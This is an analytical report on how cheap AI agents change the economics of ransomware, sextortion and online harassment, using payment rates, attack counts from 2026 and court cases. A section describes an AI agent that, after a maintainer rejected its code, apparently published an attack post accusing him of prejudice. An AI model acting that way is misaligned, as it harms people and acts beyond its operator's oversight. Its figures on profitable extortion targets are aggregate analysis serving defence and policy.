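How often companies pay is a poor guide to how often individuals will, because most of the reasons companies refuse don't apply to individuals. A company that loses customer records often has to disclose the theft even if it pays, but nobody has to tell an employer about an intimate picture, so silence is worth more to a person. Companies also have lawyers who have seen the same threat before, while a teenager may tell nobody. Coveware finds that first-time victims are especially afraid of loss, and most individuals are first-time victims. However, some frightened victims won't have the money, such as someone with $50 in savings who is asked for $500.

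Estimates of how often ordinary computer users pay ransoms can vary widely. For CryptoLocker, an early ransomware strain that police shut down in 2014, Cartwright and colleagues cite estimates that between 2% and 40% of victims paid. Police recovered a database of about 500,000 victims, so those rates imply between 10,000 and 200,000 payers. If 200,000 victims had paid even $100 each, the gang would have collected $20 million, but conservative estimates of its revenue range from $300,000 to just over $1 million. This suggests the true rate was nearer the low end, although such estimates miss some payments, and one address linked to the gang received Bitcoin worth more than $200 million.

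Very few recipients of bluff emails pay. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues' revenue figure implies at least 2,400 payers. If the senders made a profit at the highest rental price, they sent at most 2.6 billion emails, so there was at least one payer for every 1.1 million emails.

The FBI's sextortion figures don't include a payment rate, but it can be estimated from the average loss by assuming an average payment. Complainants under 20 lost $115 on average, which implies that 46% of them paid if the average payment was $250, 23% if it was $500 and about 12% if it was $1,000. Complainants in their twenties lost $330 on average, which implies that 66% paid if the average payment was $500 and 33% if it was $1,000. These rates apply to people who complained, some of whom may have received only a bluff email.

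Victims who don't report widen the range further. The earlier estimate was that the FBI hears from between one in ten and one in seven children who face a demand for money. If 23% of those who reported paid and none of the others did, only 2% to 3% of all victims paid. If shame makes payers less likely to report, the true rate could be above 23%. An analyst who needs a figure for minors should use the whole range of 2% to 23% and state that even the upper end assumes a typical payment of $500.

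Evidence from companies probably applies best to what happens after payment, since a picture is as easy to copy as a customer list. WeProtect Global Alliance found that 70% of victims who ignore a demand don't have their images distributed, so refusing carries about a 30% risk of release. Paying helps only to the extent that it lowers this risk. If we assume that 15% of victims who pay still have their images released, paying would halve the risk but leave the victim open to another demand.

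Fear makes paying look like a better bargain than it is. In Selten's model, a victim who is certain the offender will publish would pay up to half of what secrecy is worth to them, while one who puts the risk at 30% would pay at most 23%. Telling young people the 70% figure could therefore reduce how many pay and how much they send. But the figure describes offenders who had to carry out each threat themselves. If agents make publication routine, advice that repeats the figure will understate the danger.

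## Estimate who is targeted and how many, then check against 2026

Under the break-even rule, a group is worth attacking when the share who would pay exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of a failure and G the gain from a payer. Some of these numbers come from payment data and labour costs, and the rest are guesses. Together they give a rough estimate of which additional targets agents make worth attacking. We can check that estimate against several counts of attacks from 2026.

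### Which groups become worth attacking

For a large firm, G can be $400,000, the median payment among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026. For a small firm, $10,000 is reasonable, a little below Chainalysis's median payment for 2024. For a private individual, G stays at $500. These gains ignore the cost of cashing out.

The cost of a failed attempt is harder to estimate, because nobody has published what it costs to break into a firm and extort it. Suppose the labour costs $20,000 for a large firm and $5,000 for a small one, and that agents do 90% of the work at a hundredth of the price while people do the rest. The cost then falls to 10.9% of what it was, with 10% going to people and 0.9% to agents. For individuals, doing the measured stages of research and conversation by hand cost about $10.70.

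| Group | Gain per payer | Cost of a failure by hand | Break-even by hand | Cost with agents | Break-even with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | $400,000 | $20,000 | 1 in 21 | $2,180 | 1 in 184 |
| Small firms | $10,000 | $5,000 | 1 in 3 | $545 | 1 in 19 |
| Individuals | $500 | $10.70 | 1 in 48 | 13 to 98 cents | 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 500 |

Most estimates put the share of attacked companies that pay between 20% and 28%. At 20%, a gang working by hand makes $6.4 million from attacking 100 large firms, so these firms were well worth attacking before agents existed. Agents raise that to $7.8 million, but the increase gives the gang no reason to change targets.

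Agents turn extorting small firms from a loss into a profit. If 20 of 100 targets pay, a gang working by hand collects $200,000 and loses $400,000 on the failures. With agents, the failures cost about $44,000, so the gang keeps $156,000. There are also far more small firms to target, since the United States has about 6 million firms with employees and only around 20,000 of them employ 500 people or more.

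The conclusion about small firms could easily reverse, though, because the payment rates cover only firms that a gang has already broken into, and the gang also pays for break-ins that fail. If only one attempted break-in in four succeeds, a 20% payment rate means that only 1 attempt in 20 earns anything, and small firms are slightly unprofitable again. Large firms would still be far above break-even.

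Individuals fall somewhere in between. Probably 2% to 23% of minors who face a demand pay, but most strangers an offender approaches stop replying before any demand. If one in ten receives a demand and 5% of those pay, 1 in 200 of the people approached pays. An offender who spent $10.70 on each person would lose money, while an agent would make a profit even at 98 cents each.

### Are smaller firms attacked more often?

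Data from leak sites give this prediction some support. *Ransomware Victim Analysis*, by the cyber-risk ratings company Black Kite, counted 7,551 claimed victims between April 2025 and March 2026, up 25% from 6,046 a year earlier. Black Kite knew or could estimate the revenue of more than 6,000 of the 7,551. Multiplying each revenue group's share of victims by the total for each year shows how the number of victims in that group changed, provided that Black Kite had revenue figures for about the same proportion of victims in both years.

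| Annual revenue | Share in the earlier year | Share in the later year | Change in claimed victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 21.0% | 23.9% | +42% |
| $10–50 million | 40.1% | 37.4% | +16% |
| $50–100 million | 25.1% | 29.3% | +46% |
| Over $100 million | 13.9% | 9.5% | −15% |

The number of targeted firms with revenue between $1 million and $5 million roughly doubled, from a low base. But the $50–100 million group grew as fast as the smallest firms, so the shift away from very large firms is clearer than any shift towards tiny ones. The smaller groups' shares fell slightly between April and June 2026, but Black Kite considers that period too short to confirm anything.

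Breakdowns by company size are also less reliable than totals, because gangs' websites name the companies but researchers have to look up their size. NordLayer's *Ransomware report*, which draws on more than 200 such sites, says its size breakdowns may be slightly off for this reason.

Black Kite's *Who Gets Hit* covers a longer span and shows less change. It includes 13,336 incidents in North America and Europe from January 2023 to June 2026, and firms with revenue between $10 million and $1 billion accounted for 72% to 75% of incidents in every period. Within that range, the number of victims with revenue under $50 million rose from 1,171 in 2023 to 1,391 in 2024, while the number of larger victims fell. Police disrupted the LockBit gang in 2024, so a drift towards smaller firms can happen without AI.

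Coveware's clients, by contrast, have become larger. According to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from Coveware's owner Veeam, the median client in the second quarter of 2026 had 750 employees, 50% more than in the previous quarter. Firms with more than 10,000 employees rose from 14% to 19% of cases. Both trends can be real, because a shop with 15 employees and a $10,000 demand is unlikely to hire a negotiator and appear in Coveware's data.

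Small firms are also less likely to stop an attack once a gang targets them. In the Sophos survey, 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before the gang could lock data or make a demand, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. So about 66 attacks in 100 get through at the smaller firms and 54 at the larger ones. My calculation used the same payment rate for both groups. If firms of both sizes pay equally often once an attack gets through, it understates the appeal of small firms by about a fifth.

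### People chosen for their public profiles

In October 2026 Coveware published an open letter to senior partners at law firms, warning that several gangs were targeting them personally. The gangs prepare convincing phone calls using the profile pages on firms' websites, which list each partner's contact details and practice. Coveware expects the campaign to reach most of the 100 largest American law firms before it ends.

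This fits Herley's account of when it is profitable to give victims individual attention, because outsiders can tell that a senior partner holds valuable secrets. It's weaker evidence about agents, because the Silent Ransom Group's deceptions took human work. An AI tool can research a partner for a few cents, but the saving hardly matters to an attacker who may receive $400,000. Cheap research matters more for lawyers at small firms, because no attacker would have spent an afternoon researching them.

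Choosing victims individually is fairly new for ransomware gangs. In 2025 Coveware estimated that until then 99% of the market had been purely opportunistic, meaning gangs attacked whichever firms they could get into. The Medusa gang has since tried to buy access to a much larger target than usual. According to Veeam, it offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom, and later 25%, for access through a work computer.

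Some private individuals attract offenders for similar reasons. TechRepublic's *FBI, NCAA Warn Hackers Are Targeting College Athletes’ Private Photos* (2026) describes a joint campaign by the FBI and the NCAA, which runs American college sport. Athletes with large followings and sponsorship deals are easy to find and have more to lose if someone releases a private picture. Neither organisation has disclosed the number of athletes attacked.

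The FBI's wider warning of August 2026, about offenders who break into accounts to steal intimate images, describes both approaches. Some offenders pursue a particular person, and others try large numbers of passwords and take whatever accounts they can open. The warning doesn't mention AI, but it describes a crime in which the victim's savings hardly matter, because the offender can sell the images to other people. Someone with only $50 can therefore still be a target, even though extorting them by hand wouldn't be worth the effort.

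A gang can also use stolen files to find more victims. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete the stolen data after an attack in June 2026. The gang later began naming MIP's clients on its leak site to get ransoms from them too. Agents that can sort stolen files by the people and firms they concern would reduce the work this takes, and many of those clients will be smaller than the company that lost the files.

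### Why the number of attacks can't grow without limit

Suppose an attack takes ten hours of work, and agents do nine of those hours a hundred times faster. The nine hours shrink to about five and a half minutes, but the tenth still takes an hour. Someone working forty hours a week goes from 4 attacks a week to about 37, roughly nine times as many. Even if the agents took no time at all, the limit would be 40.

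Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor of s, output rises by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.9 and s at 100, the result is 9.2. Making the agents ten times faster raises it only to 9.9, whereas raising p to 0.99 instead gives about 50. An analyst therefore learns more by finding out which tasks still need a person than by measuring how fast the agents are.

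The stage at which an attack needs people also matters. If staff are needed only to settle with victims who agree to pay, staffing limits how many payments a gang can handle but has little effect on how many firms it can threaten. A gang that can settle ten payments a week can attack 50 firms a week if 20% pay, and 1,000 if 1% pay.

One gang seems to have reached such a limit in autumn 2026. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli response firm Sygnia, described the case in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). An American company gave in to a ransomware gang and tried to pay, and the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." A shortage of staff is the most likely explanation, because keeping a willing payer waiting risks losing the money. But this is a second-hand account of one case,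 and the gang may have been stalling for another reason.

Gangs can recruit more people, but recruits want a share of the ransom, and each one is another person who could talk to the police.

Defenders are short of people too. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. The shortage could raise payment rates, and so gangs' income, even if gangs get no better at extortion, because the rates of about 20% come from victims who had professional help. If 30 victims in 100 can't get help and pay at the 48% rate that Sophos found among organisations with locked data, the overall rate rises from 20% to about 28%.

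### Scenarios built on 2025 revenue

Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025. The quarterly payment rates Veeam gives for Coveware's clients averaged 24% that year. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* recorded 7,419 attacks that year, mostly from leak sites. If those victims were the 76% who didn't pay, gangs attacked about 9,800 organisations in all, which the scenarios round to 10,000. If 24% of those 10,000 paid, the average payment was about $342,000, and every scenario uses that figure.

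| Scenario | Organisations attacked | Payment rate | Payers | Revenue | Attacked but didn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10,000 | 24% | 2,400 | $820 million | 7,600 |
| Twice the volume, half the rate | 20,000 | 12% | 2,400 | $820 million | 17,600 |
| Twice the volume, same rate | 20,000 | 24% | 4,800 | $1.64 billion | 15,200 |
| Five times the volume, half the rate | 50,000 | 12% | 6,000 | $2.05 billion | 44,000 |
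| Nine times the volume, a fifth of the rate | 90,000 | 4.8% | 4,320 | $1.48 billion | 85,680 |

Revenue is proportional to attack volume times the payment rate, so doubling the volume and halving the payment rate leaves it at $820 million. The number of organisations that are attacked and don't pay still more than doubles. The last row combines the limit from Amdahl's law with a fall in payment rates about as steep as the one in Cl0p's 2023 campaigns. In that row, gangs earn less than in the row above but attack 40,000 more organisations.

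The 2025 data looked like a mild version of the second row. Comparitech's count of attacks rose 32% from 5,631 in 2024, while Chainalysis's revenue total changed little.

The weakest assumption is the constant payment. Suppose gangs keep all their existing business and also attack 10,000 small firms, of which 10% pay $10,000 each. Revenue rises by $10 million, or about 1%, so revenue totals would barely show that the number of organisations attacked had doubled. With agents, the 9,000 failed attacks cost $545 each, or about $4.9 million in total, so the gangs still make a profit.

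The same arithmetic applies to individuals, who made most of the 89,129 extortion complaints the FBI received in 2025. If offenders threatened twice as many people and the share who paid fell by half, losses would stay the same but complaints would double to about 178,000, assuming people reported at the same rate.

### Claimed victims in 2026

The first half of 2026 was only a little busier than the first half of 2025. Inside IT reports that Bitdefender's count of claimed victims rose 6% to 4,641. NordStellar, another security company, had almost the same count as Bitdefender for the first half of 2025, but its count rose 20% to 5,257 in the first half of 2026, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Ransomware Attacks up 20% Year-Over-Year* (2026). Security Point Break (2026) reports that GuidePoint's first-quarter count rose 3%, from 2,063 to 2,135.

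The third quarter set a record. Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks, 27% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to Coker. Check Point, another security company, counted 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) also describes new highs.

The 61% overstates how fast claimed victims were increasing, because the summer of 2025 was quiet. Black Kite counted an average of 484 claimed victims a month between April and September 2025, and 775 a month over the following six months. Much of the increase had therefore happened by the end of 2025. Check Point's monthly count rose from 964 in July to 1,042 in August, then fell to 824 in September.

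By early October, victims had confirmed only 247 (9%) of the 2,627 attacks Comparitech recorded, compared with 16% of the attacks in its report for 2025. Companies often take months to acknowledge an attack, which explains some of the gap. The rest could be because gangs are making more false claims.

The lower counts for the first half and the third quarter add up to 7,268 claimed victims in nine months, and the higher ones to 8,087. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, 2026 will end with 1.3 to 1.5 times the 7,419 attacks that Comparitech recorded for 2025. About 21% of victims in Coveware's data have paid in 2026, down from 24%. At that rate, and with the same average payment, revenue for the year would be between $0.9 billion and $1.0 billion. This estimate is rough because it mixes counts from different companies. Chainalysis's first total for 2026 may be lower, since its first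 totals tend to be undercounts.

### The October surge

Most of the 16 firms in the Reuters survey reported large increases in October 2026, many between 30% and 100%. Thirteen firms gave a figure or described the trend clearly enough to compare.

| Firm | What it counted | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Calls from regular customers | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Tripled from a year earlier |
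| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% from a year earlier |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% from a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% from a year earlier; severe cases level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% from a year earlier |
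| Sophos | Incidents | Flat; billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat |

The median change is a rise of about two-thirds, leaving out GuidePoint and Wiz, which counted requests for help. Requests can rise much faster than attacks in a month of alarming news, because a nervous company may call its security firm just to check that nothing has happened. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October, and European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

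Incident counts can also be too low, because a response firm with no free staff can't take on more cases. The victims Sygnia turned away may not appear in anyone's count. This might help explain flat counts at some firms, though neither Sophos nor Huntress told Reuters that it had turned victims away. Huntress mostly protects small and medium-sized businesses, so its flat count is evidence against a sudden increase in attacks on small firms.

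All these figures cover breaches of every kind, including theft and spying, and come from firms that sell protection against breaches. They can't go straight into the scenario table as figures for extortion attempts.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

The best official evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent software built for security testing, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

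Only three weeks earlier, the agency's head had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC gives no number for the rise and doesn't say how many of the attacks were extortion.

An analyst can put a rough limit on AI's share of the claimed victims by estimating how many there would have been if earlier growth had continued. Comparitech's third-quarter figures imply about 1,630 attacks in the same quarter of 2025. The excess over the projected number depends heavily on the growth rate used.

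| Assumed growth without a new cause | Expected in Q3 2026 | Excess over expected | Excess as a share of 2,627 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, as in Bitdefender's first half | About 1,730 | About 900 | 34% |
| 32%, Comparitech's growth in 2025 | About 2,150 | About 470 | 18% |
| 50%, eCrime.ch's growth in 2025 | About 2,450 | About 180 | 7% |

So something new in 2026 might account for 7% to 34% of the quarter's claimed victims. AI is only one possible cause. It may also have contributed to the growth in 2025, in which case its total effect would be larger.

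The number of gangs is another candidate. Check Point found 117 gangs naming victims in the third quarter, 42 of them for the first time, up from 91 gangs in the second, Pogorelec reports. The ten busiest gangs accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. The insurer Travelers points out in PropertyCasualty360's *Travelers ransomware attacks hit near record high* (2026) that arresting one gang does less good when many share the work. Travelers also found that ransomware activity had tripled since 2022, and most of that growth came before criminals had capable agents.

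Ferhat Dikbiyik, who leads research at Black Kite, suggests that there are so many new gangs because AI coding tools let people without the skill to write ransomware start their own, though he says he can't prove it. New groups in Black Kite's data last a median of 4.9 months, compared with 12.8 for the previous generation, which would fit hastily written software that soon breaks. Coveware's cases offer little evidence either way, since the share involving lone attackers rose from 13% to 17% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 6% in the third.

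Gangs also decide when to publish names. DeadLock posted most of its victims in a single batch in July, apparently from older attacks. Refusals to pay lengthen the lists too, but a fall in the payment rate from 23% to 20% would make them only about 4% longer.

Connolly is sceptical that AI attacks work well, and points out that Iran and Russia have attacked data centres with weapons when a cyberattack might have been cheaper. Those attacks are weak evidence about extortion, because a government trying to destroy a well-defended building has a much harder task than a gang looking for any company with a forgotten password.

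Rapid7's figures are more informative. Minor intrusions increased sharply while severe cases stayed level, as one would expect if agents made attempts cheap without making many more of them succeed. The NCSC also found the agents' activity easy to detect, so defenders may be counting failed attacks that a careful human would never have made. The number of severe cases is the better guide for estimating ransoms, and few of the surveyed firms reported any.

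## Estimate harassment, where nobody needs to be paid

Analysts can't use payment data to estimate harassment, because a harasser can succeed without receiving any money. They have to start from what harassers want and what it costs harassers to get it.

### The harasser's decision

Someone who wants to hurt another person will act when:

satisfaction > effort + expected punishment

Satisfaction is the most money or time the harasser would give to see the target suffer. Expected punishment is, as before, the chance of arrest multiplied by what the offender would lose if arrested.

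Harassment lacks several of the limits on extortion. Targets can't protect themselves by refusing to pay, and harassers don't need to cash out any money. Several harassers can also all get what they want from the same target, whereas extortionists have to share what the target can pay. Harassers do usually need the target to notice, so a filter that hides their messages can reduce their satisfaction.

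Suppose that 1,000 people are angry with a local politician and each considers sending 1,000 different abusive messages. At a minute per message, writing them takes almost 17 hours, or $83 of the harasser's time at $5 an hour. An agent that writes them for a cent each costs $10, plus half an hour of the harasser's time, for a total of $12.50. If the expected punishment is equivalent to $5, harassment is worthwhile for people who value the revenge at $88 or more without an agent, and at $17.50 or more with one. If five of the 1,000 people value it at $88 or more and 60 value it at $17.50 or more, the number of harassers rises twelvefold. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many people hold grudges of each strength.

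As with extortion, the risk of arrest matters more when harassment takes less effort. Expected punishment makes up 6% of the cost of harassing by hand and 29% of the cost with an agent. Doubling the expected punishment would therefore deter a larger share of people who use agents than of people who harass by hand.

Effort hardly deters the most determined harassers. KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026) reports that Percy Bryant called his victim about 600 times in one week, according to prosecutors. At two minutes a call, that would have taken 20 hours. An agent could have saved him time, but he was already willing to make the calls himself. Most of the new harassers that agents create would be people who now give up after an evening.

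### What a thousand messages cost each side

Assume again that an agent writes 1,000 distinct messages at a cent each, and that the target needs 15 seconds to decide whether each one is abuse or something that matters. The harasser spends $10, and the target spends 4 hours and 10 minutes. If the target's time is worth $30 an hour, the sorting costs $125. A harasser who wrote the messages by hand, at one minute each, would spend four minutes for every minute the target lost.

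Harassing someone with a flood of messages works only if the messages differ, because one filter rule can delete a thousand copies of the same text. Agents can vary the messages at almost no cost.

The target can use AI to sort messages too. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes a language model that used the surrounding conversation to identify harassment better than two other classifiers. If sorting also costs a cent per message, the target spends $10 on 1,000 messages, the same as the harasser.

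Some of the burden would remain, because filters make mistakes. If a filter hides 3% of genuine messages, a target who receives 100 of them misses three, and one could be from a client or a doctor. Someone who has received death threats may also need to read them to judge the danger or give evidence to the police.

### How common harassment already is

About four in ten Americans had experienced online harassment at some point in their lives, according to Pew Research Center's *The State of Online Harassment* (2021), and half of them thought politics was the reason. ADL (2024), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, provides a better baseline for annual estimates. In early 2024, it found that 22% of adults had experienced severe online harassment in the previous 12 months, up from 18% a year earlier. The share who had received physical threats rose from 7% to 10%.

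In AP-NORC's *Most Jewish Americans think antisemitism is a serious problem that has escalated* (2026), about two in ten Jewish adults said someone had harassed them verbally or online in the past year because of their faith. This figure can't be compared directly with ADL's 22%, since it covers only one motive and includes insults in person.

ADL suggested several possible causes for the increase it reported, including the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, weaker enforcement by platforms and generative AI. Another four-point rise would therefore not by itself show that agents were responsible.

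Police complaints are an even less reliable measure of harassment. If 22% of 250 million American adults experience severe harassment in a year, that is 55 million people, or about 2,500 for each of the 21,557 harassment and stalking complaints the FBI received in 2025. A small change in people's willingness to complain could hide a large change in harassment.

Surveys that ask only whether people have experienced harassment could also miss much of what agents change. If harassers send ten times as many messages to the same people, the 22% figure stays the same. An analyst also needs to ask how many messages people received, how long they spent dealing with them, and whether they closed an account, changed jobs or moved house as a result.

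### The price of a false emergency call

Some harassers hire others, and the prices help show what limits this kind of harassment. Swatting is making a false emergency call to send armed police to a home, school or other building. The caller may want to frighten a particular victim or cause as much disruption as possible.

The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) reports a survey of emergency communications workers. Of 766 respondents, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the previous year, and 68 had dealt with more than ten. Taking the lowest number in each answer range gives a total of about 1,800 incidents. The true total for these respondents could be much higher, although two people from the same centre may have counted the same call. People who had dealt with swatting were probably also more likely to answer the survey.

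Respondents reported 262 encounters with AI-generated voices, which they recognised by a robotic tone, flat delivery or unusual phrasing. They may have missed convincing voices and mistaken some human callers for machines. Harassers were using synthetic voices before today's agents. In 2023, Vice examined 35 recordings posted by a swatter called Torswats and found that all but two seemed to use a synthetic voice.

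Torswats charged $50 for a swatting call about a home and $75 for one about a school. The Public Safety Threat Alliance gives the same range in 2026, but may be repeating the old price list. *Observations from the Depths #1* (Argentino, 2025) reports that a group called Purgatory charged $20 to target a school or university. The group raised its price to $95 after a wave of calls to American universities in August 2025, according to IBTimes UK, which cites Wired.

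At $5 an hour, the labour for a ten-minute call costs about 83 cents, or 1% to 4% of Purgatory's prices for swatting. The rest of the price presumably covers the risk of arrest and the group's reputation, so agents can't make hired swatting much cheaper by saving labour. A customer who used an agent instead would save the fee but take on the risk of arrest.

Money is only part of the motive. GPAHE, a group that monitors extremism, listened as a Purgatory member made hoax calls to universities while others in the chat laughed. Members of the wider network Purgatory belongs to gain status when their crimes attract media attention. The price increase fits this motive, because the publicity made Purgatory better known without making the calls any harder.

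Harassment can cause harm far greater than the fee paid for it. Villanova University in Pennsylvania issued its first alert about a false report of a gunman at 4:35 pm on 21 August 2025 and gave the all-clear at 6 pm. If 30 officers spent those 85 minutes on campus at $50 an hour each, the police response alone cost about $2,100. Campus Safety's *School Swatting Threats* (2024) cites a researcher who counted at least 210 such threats against schools in one month of 2023.

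Swatters do go to prison. Alan Filion, a California teenager who advertised his services online, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls and received a 48-month sentence, according to the Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. That is about four days in prison per call. Forty calls would probably have brought more than a tenth of that sentence, so later calls probably added less punishment than earlier ones. WHYY's *Villanova University 2025 swatting hoax* reports that federal prosecutors have also charged a juvenile over the Villanova call.

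### Harassment as pressure to pay

Extortionists also harass people to make them pay. Coveware warned in early 2026 that gangs were using bolder and more dangerous tactics against companies that replied to them, including swatting executives. In Selten's model, victims pay more to a criminal who seems willing to do damage out of anger, so these tactics could raise the ransom.

At $75 a call, swatting pays for itself if one call in about 4,300 produces an extra ransom of $325,000, the median among Coveware's clients in late 2025. The risk of a much longer prison sentence probably deters gangs more than the fee does. AI agents add little to swatting, but they could make it cheaper to keep contacting a company's staff and customers during a negotiation.

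It is unclear whether this pressure works. In the quarter before the warning, the payment rate among Coveware's clients had fallen to a then-record low. Harassment may even put companies off negotiating, since Coveware says engaging with a gang now carries substantial risk. In two other series of mass data thefts, it found that most victims chose not to reply.

An apparent extortion attempt can also be harassment. The Public Safety Threat Alliance describes a March 2026 call to a police dispatcher in which the caller used an AI-generated voice and threatened to detonate a bomb unless paid $10,000. Police departments rarely pay such demands, so the caller may have wanted the disruption more than the money.

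### Stalkers who used chatbots

Court cases provide better evidence about how harassers have used AI than predictions do, although they cover only people who were caught.

James Florence harassed more than a dozen women in Massachusetts over 16 years, using 62 accounts. According to the Justice Department's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he gave at least three chatbots one victim's name, picture and personal details. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to find her. This is the closest of the prosecuted cases here to harassment by an agent, because the chatbots impersonated her without Florence typing each reply. But he began in 2008, long before such tools existed, and much of the abuse involved hacked accounts and doctored photographs.

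Brett Dadig pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women in several states. The indictment described how he relied on advice from an AI chatbot, according to the Justice Department's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). Dadig claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged him to continue (Ward, 2025). He followed women from work and went to their homes himself. A court sentenced him to several years in prison in October, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

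James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed former partners, had more than 24 AI platforms installed on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He used AI to forge sexual images and also made threats by phone, voicemail and text. He was sentenced in September 2026, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026).

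In these three cases, AI supplied images, impersonation or advice to men who were already putting a lot of effort into harassing people, so the cases can't show how many less determined people will start because harassment has become easier. Using a commercial chatbot can also increase the risk of arrest. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports on a Florida man who pleaded guilty in August.

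### An agent that may have acted by itself

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. Shambaugh had rejected a small code change from the agent. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. PC Gamer quotes Shambaugh as saying that the post used the language of oppression.

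The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator said most instructions to the agent were five to ten words long, and the agent was supposed to handle replies itself. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

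In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The agent's activity supports the first explanation. Shambaugh found that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. But the records cover only its public activity, so they don't rule out private messages from the operator, and nobody has verified the operator's account.

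When people tell agents to harass someone, the number of attacks depends on how many people want to do it at the new price, but when agents do it unprompted, the number depends on how many agents are running and how often they misbehave. If a million agents each had a request refused ten times a year, and one refusal in 100,000 led to an attack, there would be 100 attacks a year. Both rates are assumptions, and a single case is not enough to estimate either. The threat of punishment could still reduce unprompted attacks if it made operators supervise their agents.

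The harm to Shambaugh also spread after the first post. He spent hours that day writing a response. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article about the case with quotations that AI had invented and attributed to him. It later withdrew the article and apologised.

### People the target knows, and crowds

There is good reason to doubt that cheap agents will increase serious harassment in proportion to the number of messages, because much of the fear comes from who is behind them. Florence's victims had thought of him as a friend, relative or ally, and Dadig's had seen him at their workplaces. Many messages from invented strangers may frighten a target less than one from a man who knows where the target lives.

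Shambaugh's reaction supports this. He knew that an agent had written the post, so he didn't take it as a sign that an obsessive person might want to hurt him physically. But many targets won't know whether a person or an agent is behind the abuse, and those who learn to dismiss abuse as automated could miss a real threat.

Agents might also imitate a crowd. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, predict that thousands of AI personas could harass politicians, journalists and academics while appearing to be unconnected people. They worry that targets will withdraw from public life before anyone recognises the campaign as artificial. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) notes that the components already exist, but fully autonomous swarms are not yet proven to be in wide use.

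An agent can also draw real people into the harassment. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that an agent can start a pile-on that people then join. Florence similarly posted his victims' details and urged strangers to contact them. Many of the women were still receiving threats from those strangers when he went to prison.

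An analyst should estimate messages, fake accounts and written attacks separately from in-person stalking, because agents could multiply the first group many times over but don't make it faster to follow someone home. The increase in people who join in the harassment lies between the two, because agents can easily publish an accusation but can't make anyone care about it.

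## Defend by blocking payment routes

An analyst can test any defence, whether by banks, platforms, AI companies, lawmakers or police, by asking if it raises a cost that agents have lowered or one they have not. A filter that forces an offender to rewrite a message raises the cost of writing, which agents have cut from ten minutes of work to a few cents. A bank that closes the account where an offender collects money raises the cost of cashing out, which agents have hardly changed.

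The table shows an offender's profit from approaching 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 would pay $500 each. The figures are invented.

| Defence | Profit if a failure costs $20 | Profit if a failure costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $320,000 | $498,200 |
| Doubles the cost of a failure | $140,000 | $496,400 |
| Stops half of the payments | $60,000 | $248,100 |

Doubling the cost of a failure removes more than half of the profit when people do the work, but less than 1% when agents do. Stopping half of the payments removes at least half of the profit in both cases. Raising a cost that agents have lowered can still work as a defence, but the cost has to rise many times over.

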